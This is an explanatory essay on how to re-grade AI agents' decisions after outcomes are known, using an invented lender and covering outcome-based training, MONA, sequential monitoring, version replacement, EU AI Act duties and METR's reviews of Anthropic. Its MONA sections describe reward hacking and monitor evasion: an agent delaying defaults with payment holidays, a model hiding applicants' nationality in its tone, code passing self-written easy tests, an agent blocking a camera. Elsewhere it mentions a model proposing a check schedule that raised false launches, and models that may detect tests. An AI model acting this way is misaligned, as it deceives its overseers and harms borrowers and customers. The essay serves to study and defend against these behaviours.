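| 10 | 676 runs |
| 60 | 95 runs |
| 100 | 20 runs |
| 200 | Less than one run |

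Developers often clip the ratio at each step, limiting how far it can move from 1. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses a range of 0.8 to 1.2 in one of its methods. Clipping keeps training stable but makes the correction inexact. The error is probably small when the old version is a slightly earlier copy from the same training, and could be large when the lender retired that version months ago.

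### Ratings given after the consequences

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when raters learn the consequences of a chatbot's advice before they judge it. In their main experiment, a customer in an online shop wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of all three products on offer, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them.

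A larger AI model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. For immediate feedback, it gave its preference after deciding whether to buy but before learning whether the product was suitable. For hindsight feedback, it first saw a simulated consequence, such as learning that its new television lacked 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons for each task.

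The benefit to customers was scored from −1 for buying an unsuitable product, through 0 for buying nothing, to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. As training with immediate feedback went on, customers' satisfaction rose while their benefit fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the hindsight-trained chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions did.

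Liang and colleagues then tried the chatbots on 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained with immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight:

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the consequence (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

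Customer ratings collected at the end of the conversation would have shown almost no difference between the two chatbots. Hindsight training works because the chatbot can influence how good a customer expects a television to be, but not how good it is. The simulation keeps this true by working out the consequences without using the chatbot's claims.

The lender should be careful about copying this method. The chatbot could see the products' features, so a customer's disappointment was good evidence that it had misled them. A default is much weaker evidence against a lender's agent, and seeing it could bias the raters. Hindsight would be more useful for judging what the agent told applicants about facts it had, such as the fees on a loan. The simulated consequences were also simple, and Liang and colleagues accept that multi-stage decisions would need something more elaborate.

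### Rewarding forecasts with real events

Using real outcomes as rewards is easiest in forecasting, because a forecast usually doesn't affect the event. Trainers can score any number of forecasts against one event, including those of a model that didn't exist when the event happened. This avoids two of the lender's problems: each case allows only one attempt, and the version that made the decision has since been retired.

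Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, the model read news headlines and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. The researchers later added 100,000 software-generated questions.

A model can cheat at this task without meaning to if information about the answer reaches it early. Turtel and colleagues took several precautions against such leakage:

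- The model saw only headlines from before the date of its forecast.
- Every forecast in the test came after the last training question had been settled.
- The test included only questions originally due to close by the time the researchers built it. Otherwise, a question such as "Will this happen before 2030?" could appear in the test only because the event had already happened.
- Another AI model looked for news stories with the wrong date, and the researchers removed the affected questions from the test.

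Training also used each question only once, in date order. Models trained on the questions more than once began to memorise the outcomes.

The results on 1,265 test questions were as follows, with lower numbers better in both columns:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
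| OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on outcomes clearly helped, and the small model did slightly better than o1, though much worse than the market. Its predictions may still have contained some information missing from the market's, because it made a profit of $52 in a simulation that placed a small bet on every question, compared with $39 for o1.

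Some versions became badly overconfident. GRPO, a common training method, compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, so small and large differences count about equally. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening, and the model's four forecasts are 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. If the event doesn't happen, the 1% forecast scores 0.0015 higher than the 4% forecast. If it does happen, the 1% forecast scores 0.0585 lower. That rare penalty is 39 times as large as the gain, which should be enough to stop the model from drifting down to 1%. But after the division, the two are almost the same size, so the frequent gains outweigh the rare penalty and training pushes the forecasts towards zero.

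Without safeguards, the model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Leaving out the division reduced that share to 7.9%, but some answers turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Penalizing such answers made both problems less common. The lender would need to watch for the same overconfidence, because most of its borrowers have a low risk of default. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats extreme forecasts as a likely sign that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests stopping training early to prevent them.

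Later projects extend the method. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models on real events without human labelling and reports that this improves their accuracy and calibration. In *FutureWorld* (2026), models forecast events that haven't happened yet. The system stores each run and fills in the reward once the result is known. Three open models improved over successive days of training. Asking about the real future is the surest way to prevent leakage, but developers have to wait for the answers. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses an event's outcome to train an agent that researches the event over several dates, whereas most earlier work trained models to make single forecasts.

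The lender could train its agent in the same way to predict whether borrowers will default, and let people set the rules for approving loans. The lender should not let the forecasting agent deal with borrowers after approval. Otherwise, it could improve its score by refusing to help the people it expected to default.

### When an agent learns to improve the measurement

The main safety objection to rewarding distant outcomes is that an agent may learn to reach them by means nobody approved, or to influence the follow-up. Suppose the lender's agent also decides who gets a payment holiday, and the lender rewards it for every loan that doesn't default within 12 months. The agent could grant holidays in month 11 to borrowers who are about to default, so that they default in month 13 instead. If it does this with 60 of the 300 borrowers who would have defaulted, the measured default rate falls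 from 5% to 4%, even though the same number of borrowers eventually default.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designer doesn't want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) are most concerned about hacks that need several steps, none of which is enough alone. These are hard to spot because each step can look reasonable. Approving a risky borrower may be a fair judgement, and granting a payment holiday may be a kindness, but together they show that the agent is taking on bad loans and hiding the defaults.

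Penalising the tricks that a monitor catches may not solve the problem, because the agent could learn to hide them. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

### How MONA works

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It rewards each step using a forecast of how useful that step will be, and the forecaster, called the overseer, must make it without seeing what actually happens later. The overseer can be a person or another AI model. In simplified form, training tries to maximise one of these totals at step t:

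- ordinary reinforcement learning: rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T
- MONA: rₜ + Aₜ

Here rₜ is the immediate reward and Aₜ is the overseer's approval. Ordinary training rewards a step that sets up a trick if the trick later succeeds, whereas MONA gives the step only its immediate reward and the overseer's approval at the time. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer can see why each step is useful.

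Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three artificial settings. In one, an AI model reviews loan applications in two steps. It first rewrites the application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant after reading only the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten application.

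With ordinary training, the model scored higher than was possible without access to the applicant's nationality, and the monitor detected almost nothing. The model had learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but for an identical English applicant it warned that the same income left very little to spare. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. MONA training used the same rewards for each step but did not pass the reward for the final decision back to the first step. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as was possible without the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

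In the second setting, a model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code, as measured by independent tests.

The third is a simple grid in which the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. Heath (2026) confirmed the contrast in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using results that MONA's developers had released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of attempts, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

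These demonstrations were built to make cheating easy to see. Two of them have only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. The demonstrations show that the method can work, but not how often it would help an agent doing real work.

MONA doesn't stop an agent from deceiving the overseer within a single step. The flattering chatbot in Liang and colleagues' experiment shows this kind of deception, since it raised its reward by making customers too optimistic. Hindsight feedback addresses the problem, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that it brings back the incentive for tricks that span several steps. They would keep the forecasts and find other ways to help the overseer recognize a misleading step.

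### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent won't learn a brilliant strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have rewarded it. Similarly, if an odd pattern in bank statements predicted repayment for reasons nobody understood, the lender's agent could learn to use it if trained on outcomes, but a MONA agent would have no reason to. But the pattern might be a proxy for nationality, in which case the lender would be better off without it.

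The loss in performance could be small if judging a plan is much easier than inventing one. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said that he often recognises a student's research idea as excellent although he would not have thought of it himself. He therefore expects that people could train an agent to do better research than they can. But he said that the loss still needs testing in more realistic settings. In 2025, he and his colleagues advised against using MONA for that year's systems, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

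### Teaching the overseer instead of the agent

The lender could use late verdicts to improve the overseer, and reward the agent only for the overseer's approval. Suppose the overseer predicted that 3% of a group of seasonal workers would default, and 9% did. Reviewers might find that the repayment schedules required payments in months when these borrowers had no work. The overseer could then approve schedules that follow the borrowers' income, and the next version of the agent would learn to offer them.

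This removes the direct incentive to manipulate the follow-up, because the agent gets its reward for each step before the outcome exists. A payment holiday in month 11 can't raise the reward for an approval in month 1. But the agent can still learn to manipulate the follow-up indirectly if the overseer is an AI model that the lender trains to predict the 12-month outcome. The overseer will learn that loans with late payment holidays rarely default within the window. It will then approve more of those holidays, and the next version of the agent will learn from the overseer to use them.

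Farquhar and colleagues found a quicker form of this problem in the loan experiment. They had a fixed copy of the model make a decision using each rewritten application, and based approval of the rewrite on the result. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, and the fixed copy picked up the signal. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah therefore rule out step-by-step rewards that developers work out backwards from outcomes. An overseer that has only learned which steps come before good outcomes is close to breaking that rule.

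Better forecasts become dangerous when an overseer can tell that a plan will produce a good result but not that it does so improperly, a case discussed in Filan's interview with Lindner. An overseer who doesn't see that a trick will pay off won't reward it, and neither will one who sees the payoff and understands the trick. Lindner thought a person thinking a plan through was unlikely to see the payoff but miss the trick, but agreed that this could happen with a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. A model trained on thousands of loan outcomes has the same weakness, because it can learn that something works without learning why.

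The lender can reduce this risk by giving the overseer reasons as well as results. Before a finding changes what the overseer approves, someone should have to explain how the step helps the borrower or the lender. The lender should also check a sample of loans well beyond the usual window. If most borrowers with a month-11 holiday have defaulted by month 24, the holidays only delayed the defaults. Before each round of training, the lender can also show the updated overseer some known tricks and make sure it still rejects them.

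These checks make the indirect path slower and easier to see, but they don't close it. There is also little evidence yet on how well a trained overseer works. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera task with models that had learned to tell intended behaviour from cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. The agent may have avoided cheating only because it had learned to do very little.

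## Deciding whether to keep an agent deployed

Better training helps the next version of the lender's agent, but the lender also has to decide whether to keep the current one running. It can't wait for a full year of results, so it will want to check the defaults as they arrive. But if it checks often enough, it will eventually see an alarming default rate that is only bad luck.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

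A statistical test gives a false alarm when it points to a problem that doesn't exist. Statisticians often accept a 5% chance of this on a single check. If the lender tested ten unrelated groups of loans, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Ten evenly spaced checks on one growing group share much of their data, so the chance is lower, but it is still about 19% with a standard two-sided test.

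The number of defaults varies around its expected value even when nothing is wrong. If the lender keeps checking after every good month but acts at the first bad one, the chance of a false alarm grows with each check, and the lender will have acted before any later good months could show that the alarm was false.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes an AI agent that analysed simulated 14-day trials of new features in a shopping app and decided which features to launch. It was meant to launch a useless feature no more than 5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was proposing improvements to the agent, suggested checking the results every day, which raised the rate of mistaken launches to 17%. After the researchers' safeguard rejected the change, the model proposed a rule that allowed early launches only on very strong evidence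 and adjusted the threshold for day 14.

Sequential tests work on the same principle. They require stronger evidence at each check, so the chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays at 5%.

### A test from vaccine safety

Health officials need to check for harm from a new vaccine every week while people are still receiving it. Many of them use the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Samiullah, Buttery and colleagues, in *Framework for Implementation of Poisson MaxSPRT Technique with Variations for Vaccine Safety*, credit it to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and to a 2011 paper by Kulldorff and colleagues. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 systems that monitor vaccines in nearly real time and found that 44% used the version for counts of rare events. Its formula is

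LLR = m − c + c × ln(c/m)

Here LLR is the log-likelihood ratio, c is the number of events observed so far, m is the number expected if nothing is wrong, and ln is the natural logarithm. The LLR compares the expected rate with the higher rate that best fits the observed count. It is zero when c is no larger than m, because the test is designed to detect only an excess.

The lender expects 240 defaults in a year and 40% of them, or 96, in the first six months:

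| | Six months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Observed defaults (c) | 120 | 300 |
| Expected defaults (m) | 96 | 240 |
| Statistic | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| How many times likelier the count is at the best-fitting rate | 16 | About 1,000 |

The lender compares the statistic with a critical value, which depends on how long it plans to keep checking and what chance of a false alarm it will accept. It can look up the value in published tables, such as those in Kulldorff and Silva's *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*. For a 5% chance of a false alarm over a period with 240 expected defaults, the critical value is about 4.1. The lender therefore has no signal at six months and a clear one at twelve. If defaults stay 25% above expectation and arrive evenly after month six, the statistic passes 4.1 near the end of month eight, with about 177 defaults against 142 expected.

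An ordinary test would have triggered an alarm at six months, since 120 or more defaults would occur only about 1% of the time if the true expected number were 96. The sequential test takes about two months longer in this case, but it lets the lender check the figures whenever it likes.

The formula can also react too strongly to the first few events. If one loan defaults when the lender expected only 0.005 defaults, the statistic is 4.3. Kulldorff and Silva therefore require a minimum number of events before a signal. Ruling out these early alarms allows a lower critical value afterwards, which can make the test more powerful and faster on average.

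The value of 4.1 is for a lender that checks after every default. Checking once a month gives fewer chances of a false alarm, so the value can be slightly lower. Silva and Kulldorff (2015) compare the two schedules in *Continuous Versus Group Sequential Analysis for Post-Market Drug and Vaccine Safety Surveillance*.

### What a signal leaves open

By month twelve, luck is a poor explanation for the 300 defaults, but a weak economy or the closure of one large employer could still explain the 60 extra defaults. Leite found that only 75% of vaccine studies dealt with such alternative explanations, mostly by adjusting the expected rate. If the lender bases its expected number of defaults on only a few old loans, it can use the test in *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019), which belongs to a family designed for uncertain expected counts.

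If the lender randomly divided its applications between the agent and its staff, it doesn't need an expected number of defaults. A second version of MaxSPRT, which 24% of the systems in Leite's review used, can test whether too many of the defaults come from one group. But the evidence builds up more slowly. With 300 defaults among 6,000 of the agent's loans and 240 among 6,000 of the staff's, the statistic is 3.3 instead of 6.9, because luck also affects the staff's total.

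A lender without a random split can look at loans the agent could not have influenced, such as those staff approved before the agent was deployed. If those loans also default 25% more often than expected, the agent is probably not the main cause.

A signal also reflects the strength of the evidence, so it can be clear even when the harm is small. With 600,000 loans, the lender would get a clear signal from a default rate of 4.12% instead of 4%, and it might reasonably do nothing. Likewise, the lack of a signal at six months doesn't mean the harm is small. The best estimate of the agent's default rate is already 5% by then, but the lender can't yet rule out bad luck.

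### Choosing a response

The lender has five main choices:

- continue, perhaps with closer follow-up
- narrow the agent's permissions, for example by letting staff decide the riskiest applications
- add human review before some of the agent's approvals take effect
- suspend the agent until the lender has found the cause
- withdraw it for good

Drug regulators usually change how doctors use a medicine instead of withdrawing it, and the lender has the same reason to look first at the milder choices. It should act if

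p × H > C

where p is the chance that the problem is real, H is the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of acting. The cost includes any benefit of the agent that the lender gives up.

In the earlier calibration example, 50 of the 60 extra defaults came from the 2,000 approvals that the agent itself considered riskiest. Suppose it costs $45 for an employee to decide an application and $25 to review one of the agent's approvals, and that reviewers catch half of the extra defaults among the files they see. Each default that the lender replaces with a repaid loan is worth $8,600, because it gains $600 instead of losing $8,000. If the total number of loans stays the same, the monthly figures are:

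| Choice | Extra defaults prevented | Harm prevented (H) | Cost (C) | Worth doing if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the 2,000 riskiest approvals | 25 | $215,000 | $50,000 | 23% |
| Let staff decide those 2,000 | 50 | $430,000 | $90,000 | 21% |
| Suspend the agent and let staff decide all 10,000 | 60 | $516,000 | $450,000 | 87% |

At six months the lender might put the chance of a real problem at 70%. Letting staff decide the riskiest applications would then be worth about $211,000 a month on average, while suspending the agent would lose about $89,000. The lender should therefore narrow the agent's permissions before it has a statistical signal. Suspending the agent would save money once the lender was nearly certain of the problem, but still less than narrowing its permissions would.

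These results depend on how good the replacement is. The table assumes that staff would have only the expected 240 defaults. If a weak economy raised that number to 288, suspending the agent would prevent only 12 defaults, worth about $103,000, at a cost of $450,000. Comparing the agent with a perfect decision-maker would not show this.

The rule also has to account for irreversible harm. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a fault in the agent will expose customers' bank statements, at a cost of $50 million. The expected harm is $2.5 million, so suspending the agent for a month at a cost of $450,000 is clearly worthwhile. A suspension is also easy to reverse if the lender finds no fault, whereas permanent withdrawal may mean ending contracts and retraining staff. The lender should therefore usually suspend the agent first and withdraw it only if a repair is unlikely.

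The dollar figures leave out harm to borrowers who default and to applicants whom a stricter process would refuse even though they would have repaid. The lender can add these harms to H and C, but putting a dollar value on them takes moral judgement as well as calculation.

Human review becomes difficult when an agent makes very many decisions. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August 2026. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act. A second system flagged one or two transcripts per 1,000, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. Reviewers can study 50 cases carefully, but they depend on the automatic systems to find the right ones. They therefore also need a random sample of the cases the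 monitors passed, as in a lookback.

### When the version has already been replaced

By the time an agent's decisions can be re-graded, the version that made them is often no longer in use. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August, Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. A lender that started with Opus 4 and always moved to the newest Opus model would have changed models at least three times before its first loans had been followed for 12 months. Developers usually keep older models available for a while, so the lender could have kept Opus 4 longer, but it would have missed the improvements in later models.

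Independent reviews can arrive sooner than loan outcomes and still be out of date. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's case that Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, appeared 27 days before Opus 4.5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the models Anthropic had on 15 July but came out on 5 November. The Indian Express reported that by then Anthropic had finished training two newer internal models, codenamed Model 3 and Model 4.

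| Version | Starting point | Later verdict | Delay | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Release, 22 May 2025 | METR's review, 28 October 2025 | 159 days | Opus 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | First loans, 22 May 2025 | End of a 12-month window | 365 days | Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6, among others |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Hacking incident, January 2026 | Anthropic's discovery of it, August 2026 | About 7 months | Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, among others |
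| Anthropic's models of July 2026 | 15 July 2026 | METR's review, 5 November 2026 | 113 days | Model 3 and Model 4 |

Agents change even more often than models. Sun and colleagues define a version as everything that can affect a decision, including the model, its settings, the instructions, the tools, the code and the decision thresholds. By that definition, a lender that edits its agent's instructions every month uses 12 versions in one follow-up window.

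The lender can't suspend a version it has already retired, but it still has to correct that version's mistakes and tell the people they harmed. It also has to decide how far the verdict applies to the successor. In the 2025 report that METR reviewed, Anthropic argued that its assessment would also apply to future models within a stated scope. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, had a narrower scope, covering Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models but not the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

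The lender could set a scope too by listing in advance which changes would leave its old evidence valid. The list might include new wording in the agent's letters to successful applicants, but it should not include a new method of calculating income.

### How much the old evidence shows about a successor

The most direct check is to give the new version the 10,000 old applications. Suppose it approves 5,400 of the 6,000 loans that the old version approved, on the same terms, and 300 of the applicants that the old version refused. The lender already knows the outcomes of the 5,400 loans. If 230 of them defaulted, the new version's default rate on all 5,700 approvals would have been between 4.0% and 9.3%, depending on what happened to the other 300. If those 300 had defaulted at the 10% rate in the earlier example of random lending to refused applicants, the overall rate would have been 4.6%.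 The lender should leave out any loans that it used to train the new version, because the new version may have learned their outcomes.

This check doesn't show how the new version would behave with different applicants. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office vending machine in 2025. The first attempt lost money. A second, with better models and another AI agent as chief executive, went much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An agent that does well with one lender's customers could similarly fail with another's.

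An agent can also get much worse when its model changes, even if its task stays the same. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment with an agent that tests hypotheses and should wrongly claim a finding no more than 10% of the time. When researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, the agent's error rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78.0%. The old version's good results would have been almost useless for predicting how the new one would perform.

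Old evidence is most useful when both versions share the cause of a problem. The lender can find out by changing one part at a time. Suppose the old version misread 150 of 600 weekly payslips. It used a separate tool to extract the figures, and the lender has since bought a better tool. Running both models with both tools might give these numbers of errors:

| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
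| Old model | 150 | 12 |
| New model | 144 | 9 |

The tool caused nearly all the errors. Retiring the old model would have prevented only six of them, and any other agent at the lender that uses the old tool probably has the same fault. If replacing the model had reduced the errors and replacing the tool had not, the old verdict would be much less relevant to judging the successor. The same test works for instructions, such as a policy of counting overtime as permanent pay.

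Some differences between versions can't be tested on old files. For example, the agent may also answer borrowers' questions during the loan, and a new version may do this better or worse. The lender can discount the old results by counting each old loan as a fraction of a new one. At a weight of one quarter, the 300 defaults among 6,000 loans count as 75 among 1,500. If 40 of the new version's first 1,000 loans default by the end of the window, the combined estimate is 115 ÷ 2,500, or 4.6%. The old results affect the estimate less as more of the new version's results arrive.

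No single weight is right for every case. To choose one, the lender can check how well each earlier version's default rate predicted the next version's. If it doesn't have that history, it can try several weights. If the best choice is the same with all of them, the exact weight doesn't matter.

Frequent updates can also prevent a sequential test from ever giving a signal. A smaller lender might approve 600 loans a month and replace its agent every three months, so each version approves 1,800 loans, of which 72 are expected to default. If every version has the same fault and 90 of its loans default, the statistic reaches only about 2.1 before the lender resets it to zero for the next version. If the lender combined four versions, there would be 360 defaults against 288 expected, and the statistic would reach 8.3, a clear signal.

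The lender should therefore run one test for each version and another for the whole series. If each of five tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm could be up to 25%, so the lender should set a lower limit for each test, such as 1%.

### Checking updates before release

Sun and colleagues propose a method for controlling the mistakes of an agent that keeps changing. They call it continual validation, and it tests each version before deployment instead of waiting for outcomes:

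1. The developer freezes the new version so that nobody can change it during the test.
2. A program simulates new cases in which the right answer is no, such as a useless product feature.
3. The new version and a standard method judge the same cases, and the program counts how often the new version wrongly says yes.
4. The developer deploys the version only if its error rate is convincingly below the limit in every type of case.

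The cases have to be new each time. If the developer reused a fixed set, later versions could learn to pass it without becoming reliable. At the extreme, a version could memorize the right answers for that set and answer yes to everything else.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad version will pass. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 64%. Continual validation makes the test stricter with each update. In the researchers' examples, the total chance of ever deploying a version with too high an error rate was at most 0.5%, however many updates followed. Within that total, the chance allowed was about 0.24% for the first update, 0.06% for the second and 0.002% for the tenth.

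The method was tested on the agent for product trials and on one that decides whether two medicines deliver the same amount of active substance to the body. The target for wrong approvals was 5%. Without checks, the highest rates of wrong approval were 18.3% for product trials and 9.8% for medicines. With continual validation, they were 4.4% and 4.5%. The agents' ability to recognise good products was 96% and 82% of what an ideal choice of updates would have achieved.

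One alternative was to deploy an update whenever it made the agent better at recognising good features. In the worst case, the resulting agent launched 81.7% of useless features. A lender could make the same mistake by choosing whichever version approves the most applicants who go on to repay, since a version that approves everyone would score highest.

The guarantee can still hold after a change of model, without any new test, if the model only chooses between fixed calculations. The developer can test a rule that approves a case whenever any of those calculations would approve it. No model can then do worse than the rule, whichever calculation it picks. The lender could use this by restricting its agent to three approved formulas for affordability. It would also have to check the figures entered into them, because a misread wage would make all three results unreliable.

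The guarantee covers only the kinds of cases that the developer simulates. In the medicines example, error rates stayed at or below 5% in 666 of 690 other situations and reached 5.8% at worst. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can't tell simulated cases from real ones, which may not be true of models that can detect tests. The experiments used simplified agents in which fixed code did the calculations.

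Simulating an applicant who can't afford a loan is harder than simulating a useless product feature, because the lender has to know what makes borrowers default. It can learn this from late verdicts. Once it has discovered the problem with seasonal workers, it can add them to the test cases that every later version must pass.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 72 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it. The provider must write a monitoring plan and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, but the Act doesn't prescribe a statistical test.

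Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, shortened to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

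If a credit agent shows a pattern of refusing applicants because of their ethnic origin, that could be a serious incident, since it may break EU law against discrimination. The agent's monitoring plan therefore needs to cover refusals as well as defaults.

Article 73 also affects replacement, because during its investigation a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the cause. This is another reason to keep a working copy of the old version after releasing a new one.

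Articles 72 and 73 concern high-risk systems, so in practice they will apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027, as will the duties to keep logs. Gardhouse and colleagues report that some other types of high-risk system have until 2 August 2028.

Many agents will fall outside these rules. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an agent is not automatically high-risk, because the classification depends mainly on its intended use. A general office assistant may not be high-risk, but if a lender uses it to assess borrowers, Article 25 can make the lender the provider, with the duty to monitor and report.

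Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act suits agents badly, because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that occasional oversight by regulators is enough. Article 72 partly addresses this by requiring monitoring throughout a system's life. But the provider still depends on its customers for much of the data, and a yearly summary would arrive after several versions had been replaced.

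### METR's second verdict on Anthropic's risk report

Companies can re-grade judgements about risk as well as individual decisions. Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, with reviews of past decisions, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that in that month's report Anthropic revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses. The gap had existed, unnoticed, when Anthropic made the first rating.

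METR's November review re-graded a different part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can make them safe. The threshold was progress at twice its pace before AI began to help. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold but was less confident than before.

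METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because such a threshold is meant to prompt action before serious harm is likely.

The new evidence came from a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed key staff about 15 times. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. Benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty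 (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

These figures don't prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July. The interval includes values well below two, and part of the acceleration had other causes. METR also saw results from after 15 July, when the pace may have increased, so condemning the July judgement on the basis of October's pace would be hindsight.

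But METR's doubts rested on more than later results. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the August report was less certain than the public one. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. If Brinsa's account is right, Anthropic already had evidence in August that the threshold was close, and its main fault was telling the public too firmly that it had not crossed it.

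Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to verify. He said Anthropic removed the details because they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy.

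## Who is liable when a decision turns out badly later

Retraining or suspending an agent doesn't compensate the people its earlier decisions harmed. They usually have to make a legal claim, and a court may then have to judge a decision that a retired version of the agent made years earlier.

The lender's mistakes mostly cost people money, but the clearest liability rules concern physical injury, so this section uses a different invented example. A housing company buys an agent to plan repairs. In March 2027 the agent reads an engineer's report that rates a balcony railing 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The engineer uses 1 for the worst corrosion, but the agent assumes 1 is the best and postpones the repair until 2031. A property manager approves the plan after reading the agent's summary, which describes the corrosion as minor. In March 2029 the railing breaks, and a tenant falls and injures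 her back.

The agent's developer could have prevented the fall. In February 2028 it re-graded a batch of old decisions and found that the agent had misread 50 reports in this way. It released a corrected version but didn't tell its customers about the old plans, so nobody moved the repair to an earlier date.

### Carelessness and defects

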